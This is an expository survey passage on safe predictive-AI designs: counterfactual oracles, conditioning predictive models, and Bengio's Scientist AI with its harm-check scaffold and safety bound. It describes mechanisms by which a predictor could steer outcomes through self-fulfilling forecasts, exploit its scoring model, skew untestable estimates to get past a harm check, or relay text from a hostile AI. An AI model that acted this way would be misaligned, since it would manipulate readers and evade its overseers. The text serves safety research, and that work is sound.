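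### Questions that software can score

The oracle learns only if software can score the erased answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. Asking the question therefore commits people to running the test without seeing the forecast.

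Armstrong announced a contest in *Contest* (2019), with $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions. He later had to remind entrants that each question must contain "some automated way of checking the Oracle's answer". In his own example, a funder has a million possible AI safety projects. The funder promises that if the oracle's answer is erased unread, the funder will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform a random rival.

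An ideal reward-maximiser would have reason to answer this well, but a network that has to learn from feedback would struggle. If only the named team's own result counts, the network would rarely get feedback on its answer, because the draw would include that team about once in 500,000 erasures.

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best suggestions for counterfactual oracles used them to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have produced. Dai proposed asking the oracle for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum during some future period if nobody saw its answer. A machine-learning model would score the answer by its similarity to the real posts. Dai acknowledged that the oracle might exploit weaknesses in that model, in which case a simpler measure of similarity would be safer.

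Another entrant proposed promising yourself that, if the oracle stays silent, you will wait a week and then write the most useful message you can to your past self. The oracle's task is to predict that message. The same entrant noticed that a hostile AI could take over during that week and write the message itself. An accurate oracle would then deliver the hostile AI's text to you in the present, even if the oracle had no bad motive. Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain influence in another, so it might not do this. The scenario is speculative, but it shows that rewarding an oracle for accuracy doesn't make its accurate answers safe to read.

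### When other forecasts are still public

An erasure hides only one answer, so people could still ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against doing this after an erasure, because the first could anticipate it. The first oracle's best answer would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast.

If we ignore the small chance of two erasures in a row, a backup oracle with no backup of its own answers 6 for company 20. If investors read that 6 whenever the main oracle's answer is erased, the profit on those occasions is 7.8, so the main oracle learns to answer 7.8. With two backups in line, it learns to answer 8.88, and with five, about 10.15. As more backups are added, its answer approaches 10.5, the self-consistent forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

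Rival companies could produce the same result without intending to. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups running counterfactual oracles whose erasures happen independently. When one oracle's forecast was erased, people would still be reading the others' forecasts. If two such oracles forecast company 20, each with a 1% erasure rate, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see, both oracles end up forecasting about 10.4. The commenter proposed that all the groups use the same random draw, so that all the forecasts are erased together. Both oracles would then answer 6, but competitors would have to agree to withhold their forecasts at the same times.

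Repeated questions cause similar trouble even with a single oracle. If investors read a forecast of 6 on Monday and keep reacting to it, the profit would already be 7.8 if nobody read Tuesday's answer, because erasing that answer doesn't undo the effect of Monday's. Daily forecasts of the same profit would therefore climb towards 10.5, although each correctly described what would happen if nobody read that day's answer.

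### An answer about a world the asker has left

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions even when the oracle works as intended. The answer is about a world where nobody reads it, but the asker does read it, and knew when asking that they would. He argues that if the outcome depends on what the asker believes, the answer "describes the wrong world". Armstrong conceded something similar when he announced his contest, writing that the answer might not mean anything real to us.

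Heitzig's startup founder asks what is going to happen. A counterfactual oracle would tell her 40%, which is her chance if the oracle says nothing. In Heitzig's model, hearing this lowers her chance to 31%, so the answer is no longer accurate once she has read it.

With real erasures, the question is at least meaningful, because before the draw there is a chance that nobody will read the answer, and the scoring system tests the forecast when that happens. Heitzig's objection to the original design is therefore mainly about how useful the answer is. In Holtman's version, the blank screen never appears, so the premise is always false and the forecast is never tested directly.

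When people ask for a warning, they often want to know what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman observes that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want predictions that will turn into "self-negating prophecies". A hospital wants to know that a patient has a 60% risk of returning without extra care, so that it can provide the care and reduce the risk to 10%. The forecast then looks wrong by 50 points, even though it was useful. In the earlier version of this example, where care depended on a threshold, no published forecast could be self-consistent, but there is still a clear answer to the counterfactual question of what the risk would be if nobody read the forecast.

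This defence depends on who reads the warning. Doctors respond to a high forecast by preventing the harm, but depositors who read that a bank run is likely may join it. A counterfactual forecast of a run could help a regulator and still cause harm if a newspaper published it.

Among the work that Heitzig cites as recommending counterfactual questions is a paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, the organisation developing Bengio's proposed system. Heitzig describes the simplest version of such a question as asking how likely an event is if the answer is deleted or has no effect. That description fits the overview only loosely. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for several different values of q. Their questions therefore include the effect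 of the answer, and amount to asking for points on the reaction function. For company 20, the difference looks like this:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What will the profit be if nobody reads the forecast? | 6 |
| What will it be if the forecast is 0? | 4.2 |
| What will it be if the forecast is 6? | 7.8 |
| What will it be if the forecast is 10.5? | 10.5 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle answers only the question in the top row. Investors would learn much more from the other rows, and these would largely answer Heitzig's objection, because one of them describes the world that readers will actually be in. But they are harder to check. An erasure tests the top row directly, whereas publishing a forecast of 6 tests only the row for 6. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. Developers could gather evidence by varying the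 published figures at random, but they would then be giving some investors deliberately altered forecasts.

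## Conditioning a predictive model on a chosen situation

A counterfactual oracle forecasts a world that differs from ours only in that nobody reads the answer. With a capable enough predictor, people could ask about worlds that differ in many respects. For example, they could ask what a careful team would publish after five years of work on an unsolved problem. Conditioning a predictive model means describing a situation to it and asking what someone would observe in that situation.

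In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn, Hudson and colleagues proposed using language models this way to help with difficult research, particularly on AI safety. The proposal assumes that a language model that has just finished its training on text is a predictor, not an agent that predicts well only during training.

### What a language model's "camera" records

Hubinger and colleagues start from a thought experiment by Christiano and others, in which a camera films a diamond in a vault and a predictor forecasts the footage. If a thief is going to take the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, the correct forecast is a picture of a diamond.

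A language model's "camera" is the process that produced its training data. People write things, some of their writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software collects it, filters it and splits it into tokens. A prompt works like an observation, as if this process had recorded that text. An ideal predictor would consider every situation w that could have produced the prompt and weight its predictions by how likely each one is:

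P(next text | prompt) = Σ P(w | prompt) · P(next text | w, prompt)

The user chooses the prompt, but the model supplies P(w | prompt), so the user can't choose the situation directly. Suppose the prompt says that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might predict text about a man going home to his family, while one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might predict text about an earthquake.

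This describes what a good predictor would work out, not how a network does it. A reader of the online version of *Conditioning Predictive Models* called the picture "extremely strong", and an author replied that they didn't expect a model to literally carry out this kind of inference.

Because the model predicts what its camera records, people can only condition on observations. They can specify that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is in the vault. Likewise, they can specify that a research report presented as correct exists, but not that it is correct. They can add observations, such as news coverage, signed endorsements from experts and a date other than April 1st. Each one makes a joke or a mistake less likely, but a sufficiently capable deceiver could have produced all of them.

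Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple form of conditioning with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. We can't tell from the output whether the label led the model to make its best attempt or only to predict what a more confident author would write.

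### Why the model might not steer

Suppose a minister wants a report on how to reform the banks. A system that steers outcomes would compare possible reports by what the minister would do after reading them. A conditioned predictor would estimate what an honest economist would have written. If the economist would probably have written something dull and unpersuasive, the dull report is the right prediction. The report can still affect the world, because the minister may act on it, but the model hasn't chosen it for its effects.

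But the economist may have aims, and an accurate prediction of the economist's writing would reproduce them. If the model predicted what a lobbyist would write, for example, its output would be lobbying. The proposal therefore depends on choosing a trustworthy author, which is why Hubinger and colleagues want the model to predict people rather than other AIs.

They expect this to achieve more than training a model to imitate particular people, because a predictor can extrapolate to people and circumstances it has never seen. It might, for example, predict a long run of one researcher's best days. They also argue that training a network to predict is less likely to go wrong than training it for most other aims. Once a network has a good model of the world, "predict the next token" takes very little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. They hedge this simplicity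 argument somewhat, partly because the network also has to learn which camera it is predicting.

Self-fulfilling predictions remain a problem, since training on old text doesn't determine whether the model will take account of its own influence. One remedy is to condition on a world where nobody reads the forecast, but such a world is strange because people seldom ignore a powerful predictor. A public commitment to ignore forecasts selected at random, much as in the erasure-based designs, would make it less strange.

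Hubinger and colleagues are still pessimistic about this remedy, because other predictive models in the described world might forecast what this model would have said, and people might act on those forecasts. They conclude that the described world probably can't contain any powerful AI if the remedy is to work.

A model can also end up predicting itself. If it recognises the earlier tokens of its answer as its own, it has to predict whatever it would write next, so any token is a correct prediction. Recognising its own text can be easier than writing convincingly, just as checking the factors of an enormous number is easier than finding them. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a minor problem for safety, since it would make the model useless and developers would have to fix it anyway.

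### When the likeliest author is an AI

They worry much more that the model will predict text written by another AI. In one of their tests, an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended it with a line crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name at the top of the article instead, it gave "Sophia". The test is only suggestive, because OpenAI had fine-tuned this model, which might have made it more likely to mention AI.

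Asking a predictive model for high-quality work makes it more likely to predict an AI author. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

The same reasoning applies to documents. Suppose that 1% of the documents matching a prompt are AI-written, and that an AI-written document is 50 times as likely to be excellent as a human-written one. Before the user asks for excellence, the odds of an AI author are 1 to 99. Afterwards, the odds are 50 to 99, so the chance of an AI author is 50/149, or about 34%.

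The starting share has risen since 2023. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had generated or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The table gives the chance of an AI author for different starting shares, and its columns differ in how many times more likely an AI-written document is to have the quality the user asks for.

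| AI-written share of documents | Equally likely | 50 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 24% | 24% | 94% | 99.7% |

At today's share, asking for excellence could make an AI author almost certain. But the 24% is probably too high, because it includes pages that a person wrote and an AI edited. If AI wrote only a tenth of the pages in that 24%, the chance in the middle column would be about 55%. The 24% is also an average over the web, and the share among research reports could be quite different. The factor of 50 is invented. If people were still five times likelier than AIs to write an excellent novel, asking for one would lower the chance of an AI author from 24% to 6%.

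Much AI-written text is presumably harmless, but Hubinger and colleagues see a danger when people ask for something extraordinary, such as a full solution to AI alignment within a year. Researchers are very unlikely to produce that, so a predictor might give more weight to the possibility that a hostile superintelligence wrote a fake solution to manipulate its readers.

A predictor could imitate a hostile superintelligence without being superintelligent or having seen any text written by one. It would only have to represent the possibility of one, as people already do. Its imitation would be imperfect, but you wouldn't take advice from a human expert who was trying hard to do the same. For planning purposes, Hubinger and colleagues assume that reading any such output would be fatal. That assumption is far more pessimistic than the evidence requires, and it makes their conclusions stricter.

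This also makes the method least useful when people need it most. Asking a model to predict research from the coming decades is fairly safe if dangerous AI is unlikely to appear in that time, but if it is likely to appear, the prediction will probably include work by that AI.

### Describing a world with less AI

One remedy is to describe events that would hold AI back, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a collapse in AI investment or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. These events have to be reasonably likely under the model, because an unlikely description raises suspicion again, but they don't have to be desirable.

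An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A user asks for a result that would take researchers ten years. The model assigns a 10% chance to researchers writing it, and a 20% chance to someone building a hostile AI in the meantime that then fakes it. It also assigns a 0.1% chance to a hostile AI already existing that, in the worst case, can fake anything the user describes. The user then adds a disaster to the described situation that would cut the 20% to 1% and leave the researchers' chances unchanged.

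| Described world | Researchers write it | A later AI fakes it | An existing AI fakes it | Chance of a hostile author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 10% | 20% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Disaster with a 5% chance of happening | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 68% |

The fairly plausible disaster helps a lot, but the rarer one is no better than no disaster. The existing AI could fake the evidence for it, so that AI's probability stays at 0.1% while the honest explanation becomes ten times less likely. No description of the future can lower that 0.1%. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that a real AI wouldn't know every prompt in advance and couldn't fake everything, so the true floor should be somewhat lower.

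Training a model only on older text directly lowers the minimum probability it gives to a superintelligence having already existed when the text was written. If all the text is from before 2015, for example, that probability should be almost zero. But developers couldn't train the model on anything written since, and users could ask it only about the years up to the present.

Alternatively, developers could train a model on all available text and then describe a past that didn't happen. But news from 2021 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on it might treat a description of one as fiction or as evidence of tampering.

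Models may not handle dates reliably. Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, changing only the dates. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, and it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking every training document with its true date and web address, so that users can specify both.

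Developers could also try to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns a camera that never records AIs. If a filter caught 99% of AI-written pages and removed no human-written ones, the AI-written share would fall from 24% to about 0.3%, and the chance that an excellent document has an AI author would fall from 94% to 14%. Real filters also remove human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that one detector's uncorrected output substantially overestimated the AI-written share even for the period before commercial language models existed. A hostile AI could also get people to write what it wanted, and no filter for AI-written text would catch that.

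As a backstop, users could describe a world in which all the leading laboratories build AI by a method that seems safe. If the model still predicts an AI author, it might at least predict a well-behaved one. But users would need to know which method to name. If the model's knowledge implies that the method can't work, describing a world where everyone endorses it would make the model more likely to infer that people there are mistaken or being manipulated.

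None of these descriptions helps if the model assigns some probability to its training data coming from a simulation, because anything a user describes could also happen inside a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think solving this problem will require changes to training or tools for examining the network.

### Asking for smaller steps

Predicting a shorter stretch of the future leaves less time for a hostile AI to appear in it. Users could split a research problem into parts and ask for a few months' work on each, though not every problem can be split this way. They also couldn't safely paste the result of one prediction into the prompt for the next. A year's research is much less likely to appear overnight than to take a year, so each round would make the situation stranger.

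Running many separate predictions can raise the overall risk of a hostile author. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of having one, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63%. The overall risk stays near 1% if a single fact already encoded in the model, such as whether hostile AI is feasible, determines whether the author is hostile in every prediction.

Hubinger and colleagues also recommend never asking for more than the model can do. If it can write only a competent paper, asking for a brilliant one makes it more likely to predict text written by an AI, without improving the paper. Users could prepare a series of increasingly ambitious prompts, measure the quality of the results and stop when the quality no longer improves.

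Even if all of this works, the method can safely produce only what some conceivable group of people could achieve without AI under excellent conditions in, say, five years, because anything beyond that has no plausible human author. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit and hope that work within it would be enough to help align the more capable systems that come next.

The careful prompts also protect only the people who use them. Out of curiosity, someone else with access to the same model might ask for share prices in the year they retire and receive a prediction from a future full of AI.

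### Objections from other researchers

A year after the paper appeared, Hudson (2024) was still optimistic in *The Case for Predictive Models*, but acknowledged that the paper had prompted little discussion and that even its authors had mostly moved on to other work. A commenter argued that the safety proposal was unlikely to be useful. It would beat ordinary fine-tuning only if models behaved very much like ideal predictors and users knew which situation each prompt selects. If users try prompts until the output looks good, they are selecting answers by their effect on a reader, much as training on ratings does.

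The commenter also expected conditioning to make a model less useful than reinforcement learning would. If ordinary training could make one generation of models very useful for safety research, conditioning might need a later generation to match it, and more capable models are more dangerous. A model might also recognise that it is an AI and start predicting the mediocre text of older AIs.

Hudson largely agreed about the models of the time, and agreed that bigger models are riskier. But he expected developers to build them anyway, in which case problems such as manipulated observations and self-fulfilling forecasts would appear whether or not anyone adopted the proposal. He also thought that reinforcement learning would become riskier as models became better at deception. In another discussion, he added that the analysis can be relevant even to a model that isn't exactly a predictor.

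This is a good defence of studying the dangers, but making it means conceding much of the case against the method. It also leaves the commenter's point about prompts unanswered. The user in the disaster example needs to know whether the model assigns the disaster a 5% or a 0.5% chance, and a prompt doesn't provide that information.

### After reinforcement learning

The proposal was designed for models that have only learned to predict text, but the leading models of 2026 have also had extensive reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered whether such a model might still be a predictor, with the extra training acting like a long prompt. They called this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) and judged it plausible but uncertain.

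A theoretical result by Korbak and colleagues gives it some support. Developers often include a penalty that keeps the model close to its original predictions. If training with this penalty runs to completion, the new probability of each answer x is proportional to

(old probability of x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the calculation for the excellent document. Suppose good answers originally have a probability of 1% and earn 3.9 more reward than the others. With β = 1, their odds are multiplied by e^3.9, or about 50, and their probability rises to 34%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 96%, and as β approaches zero the model gives only the answers with the highest reward.

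Hudson agreed with a reader that this equivalence holds only in the limit, and left for future work the question of how fast real training approaches that limit. The formula also doesn't predict that models trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on one kind of high-scoring answer and neglect others that are just as good.

Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which situation their training has selected. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both describe an AI, which is what the proposal tries to avoid. Companies have good reason to train assistants to present themselves as AIs, since a model that predicted a human assistant would tell users it was human.

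If the hypothesis is false, the careful prompts offer no protection. A model that predicts people well must already be able to work out how someone with a goal would pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning could lead the model to use this ability to choose its own answers rather than to predict others. The model could then steer whatever situation the user describes.

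"Conditioning Predictive Models" (2023) noted that developers spent the vast majority of their computing power on training models to predict text, and guessed that fine-tuning mostly drew out abilities the model already had. Developers have since used more reinforcement learning, which weakens that argument, particularly where the reward is for completing tasks. The view of a model as a predictor in a chosen situation therefore fits best before this later training. Researchers could test how well it fits afterwards by searching for prompts that make the original model do what the finished assistant does. If they kept finding such prompts, that would be evidence that the assistant is still a predictor in a chosen situation.

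## Training a predictor with no stake in the effects of its answers

Careful prompts offer little protection if later training has already taught a model to choose its answers for their effects. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants to train his Scientist AI from scratch and never reward it for anything its answers cause. To build it, he launched LawZero, a non-profit that started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

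In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues described two components: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested making predictions about a simulated world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. Fornasiere and colleagues later explained the aim by splitting agency into affordances (roughly, the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is supposed to have as few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible, and as much intelligence as possible.

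*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formal argument and changed how it handles forecasts that affect outcomes. In this design, software rewrites the training data, developers train a predictor on the result, and separate code then decides which of the predictor's answers to release.

### Recording who said what

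A language model learns to continue text, so it may pick up the aims of the people who wrote the text. If characters in stories resist being switched off, a good continuation will often include such resistance. The first stage of the design is meant to prevent this by turning every source into a statement that is either true or false and labelling that statement as one of two kinds.

The dataset counts direct measurements, the outputs of programs that ran, and proven theorems as factual observations. It records everything else as a statement that somebody made, with the source, date and place of publication. "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true, even though "Hello!" by itself is neither true nor false. Similarly, the dataset would record only that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s².

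The predictor still has to judge whether the claim is true. A second network, the Explainer, generates possible explanations for each record, one of which must be that the speaker's claim is true. The predictor then assigns probabilities to the explanations.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank is insolvent. The predictor had given this a 10% probability, and the newspaper would publish such a report about 80% of insolvent banks and 5% of solvent ones. The report multiplies the odds of insolvency by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, so the probability rises to 64%. If a second, equally reliable newspaper independently reaches the same conclusion, the probability rises to about 97%, but if it only copied the first, the probability stays at 64%. A model that merely continues text could learn what newspapers tend to write about the bank without working out how likely the bank is to be insolvent.

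### A target that doesn't depend on readers

In the second stage, developers train the predictor towards a fixed target. They start with a prior, P₀, which gives every possible theory of the world some probability and favours simple ones. They then update it on the dataset Dₙ, which contains n records. The target answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that someone who started from the prior should hold after seeing the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for questions about the whole world, so a network Q must approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero only when Q gives the same answers as Pₙ. They call such answers honest because the calculation doesn't include the answers' effects, but the answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

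The prior and the data determine the predictor's target before anyone reads an answer, so it always has a single target. A forecaster that developers score on live outcomes can have several correct answers to choose from.

But old records don't contain the answers to questions about the future, so the loss has to constrain those answers indirectly, by penalising answers that conflict with each other or with the theories that explain the data. The 2026 paper states what the loss must achieve but doesn't give a finished loss function.

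### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if no training signal depends on what the system's deployed answers cause. To show the danger of training without this property, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the prediction come true. Scoring him only on matches that have already been played would never reward this.

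The rule covers the loss, the way training updates the parameters, and the choice between saved versions of the predictor. It forbids rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects have happened or someone only predicts or wants them.

| Practice | Does the 2026 design allow it? |
|---|---|
| Penalising answers that differ from the fixed target | Yes |
| Asking the predictor what an answer would cause | Yes |
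| Rewarding answers for users' ratings or for profits | No |
| Choosing between saved versions by their error on the fixed data | Yes |
| Choosing between saved versions by their error after release | No |
| Adding outcomes seen after release to the data for a new training run | Yes |
| Withholding an answer because it might cause harm | Yes, in the separate code |

The fifth row excludes the kind of selection that produced steering in the experiments with population-based training.

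Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. For any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version the same way.

In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line. Put simply, the probability that it moves right is whatever the predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could move the marker to +5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and checking its accuracy would not reveal that it was doing this.

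Left and right are mirror images here, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must give forecasts at −3 and +3 that add up to 100%. This rules out steering to +5, which requires 75% at both places, but still allows steering to 0, which requires 75% at −3 and 25% at +3. The symmetry therefore doesn't prevent steering towards an outcome that is its own mirror image.

A further gap is that the rule applies to training, not to the finished predictor. The network's random starting parameters will almost certainly be lopsided. If they are equally likely to be lopsided either way, symmetric training is as likely to produce a predictor that pulls towards −5 as one that pulls towards +5, but it could still produce either. LawZero writes that a predictor trained this way "never has any reason" to change its answers for a downstream goal, but the rule establishes only that training never rewards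 such a change.

### Checking an answer for harm

The third stage puts the predictor behind ordinary code, which the paper calls the Scaffold. People write this code and can inspect it. Before releasing an answer q, the code asks the predictor how likely a harmful event H would be if it released q, and how likely H would be if it released nothing. The designers decide what counts as H. The code then calculates

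Δ = logit(probability of H if q is released) − logit(probability of H if nothing is released)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the code withholds the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the chance that releasing this number would lead to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7. Releasing the answer would then multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the code would return no prediction.

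Many answers could each pass this test and still do harm together. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and each answer adds 0.01. If the effects are additive, 1,000 answers add 10, which raises the probability of harm from one in a million to about 2%. The low-bandwidth oracle had a similar problem with combinations of short messages. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that even a perfect predictor's released answers would together stay below a second limit, A_safe. Designers could divide that limit among the answers, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

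The check also assumes that silence is the cautious choice. In the earlier hospital example, silence would leave patients without the extra care they need, and the paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

### Who chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts

The 2025 idea of a simulated world without the system would have produced forecasts for a world that readers don't live in. The 2026 design instead treats each released answer as an intervention, meaning an event that someone brings about from outside. A 90% forecast of rain is evidence of rain because forecasters look at the clouds, but it wouldn't be evidence if you had typed in the number yourself. In the same way, the predictor has to estimate what would happen if the code released q, whatever the reason for releasing it.

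A released forecast is then consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where "do" marks the intervention. This is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of the real reaction function. If there are several solutions, the code chooses among them by criteria that people have written down and audited. If there are none, it can release the number that comes closest.

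In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if released. Suppose the designers have included bank runs in H, and a run has a 10% chance when the code releases no forecast. Releasing the 10% forecast then adds no risk, while releasing the 90% forecast multiplies the odds of a run by 81. The written rules would favour the 10% forecast, and the harm check would block the 60% and 90% forecasts at any reasonable threshold.

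But if the designers defined H only as something like a mass poisoning or an AI escaping human control, none of the three forecasts would trigger the check. The paper's other suggested criteria include how closely a forecast satisfies the fixed-point condition and how well the predictor fits old data, and these don't separate the three forecasts either. Heitzig offers his rule for reporting a range as a tie-break here, although he notes that it produces a set and the design releases a single output.

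So the design moves the choice from the network to the people who write the rules. They have to say which outcomes they prefer, a task that oracles were supposed to make unnecessary. By the definition used so far, the whole system steers when its code picks the forecast with the least predicted harm. Using a written rule is much better than leaving the choice to an accident of training or a hidden criterion, because outsiders can read the rule and object to it. Designers also need only a list of serious harms, not a complete account of what is good.

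As in Heitzig's design, the network could still affect the choice by skewing estimates that nobody can test. Suppose it overestimates the probability of a run by six percentage points after every forecast of 60% or less. The code then misses the fixed points at 10% and 60% and finds only the one at 90%. Unless H includes bank runs, the code will publish 90% and the run will probably follow. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This would help the predictor learn how such effects work, but real depositors might not behave like the participants.

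### The safety bound

Training never reaches the target exactly, so the finished predictor will make errors. The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the chance that these errors make it dangerous. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the harm check would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering anything. The theorem says that at every step of training,

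probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands, each containing predictors with roughly the same loss. Before training, when the network's parameters are random, some share of the predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. Training changes the shares, and C_bad is a limit on how much it can multiply the share in any band.

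The theorem holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across the bands is too. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were instead a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small, but they have measured neither and say that neither is directly computable in practice. Their argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share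 that made all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper presents this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often related. A network that can't detect slow emotional manipulation could misjudge most of the 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one predictor in 10,000 had this flaw, and the flaw alone was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 10^−4. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors barely affect the loss.

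Measuring R_shell is also hard because randomly chosen parameters almost never give a network that predicts well enough to fall in the relevant bands. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards harmful effects, it can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, when they have some other feature that it does reward. Researchers could look for such features by testing whether anything visible during training, such as the size of the updates, predicts which networks behave dangerously in a simplified test. The argument seems reasonable for goals unrelated to prediction, but it is less convincing for a network that has learned to maximise its accuracy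 score by searching over possible answers, because the ability to search might also help it predict.

The Explainer is supposed to make such a network easier to catch, because it has to state its reasons in sentences and the predictor has to give each sentence a probability. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues admit this is only a partial solution, because a network may hold information that never appears in its sentences.

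Even if the claim about C_bad is false, the predictor approaches Pₙ with unlimited training, and its guarded answers are then as safe as those of Pₙ. This result doesn't cover any predictor that developers could finish training, and it still assumes that a perfect predictor's answers would be safe in combination.

### Feedback between one version and the next

The theorem covers one training run on a fixed dataset. Developers would presumably want to release new versions, though, and the design lets them add events since the last release to the next version's training data.

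This helps because the new data show how readers reacted. But if the first version's forecasts caused bank runs and the records don't mention those forecasts, the second version will attribute the runs to fragile banks. If the records do mention them, it can account for the possibility that the forecasts caused the runs. As with the newspaper in the bank example, though, the records still won't show what a lower forecast would have led to. Recording every published answer and who read it therefore matters as much as recording the outcome.

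A bigger problem is that the ban on selection by results after release applies only within a training run. Between runs, competition could favour steering if a company built each new version with the settings of the best-selling earlier one. Suppose one version in a million steers, and each round of competition doubles the odds that developers build on a steering version. After 20 rounds, the odds would be about even, even though no training run had rewarded steering.

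That calculation assumes that new versions inherit the tendency. If developers start each version from new random parameters, the tendency could pass on only through the data or the settings, so the effect should be much weaker. Developers could weaken it further by using only fixed tests to choose the settings. But they can't completely ignore the results of using a version, because nobody would want them to keep it in use after it had contributed to an accident.

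### Sorting the sources

Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that rewrites the sources must achieve, but not how it would work. Facts are also harder to separate from claims than their definition suggests. They give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but it is not a direct measurement, a program's output, or a theorem. Many measurements also reach the dataset through articles by researchers who may have made mistakes or invented the numbers.

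The software is supposed to be cautious and treat doubtful cases as claims. That would leave few direct facts outside mathematics and automatic sensor readings. The predictor would then have to learn what "X is true" means mostly from people's statements about X, and it could learn "experts say X" instead. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain measurements and statements from many different sources, but they treat this as an assumption to test. One test would use a myth that most websites repeat. The predictor should assign a very high probability to a website stating the myth and a very low probability to the myth being true.

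### Misuse, several predictors and agents

The theorem doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. The harm check may stop some of them, as in the toxin example, but the theorem puts no limit on how many would succeed.

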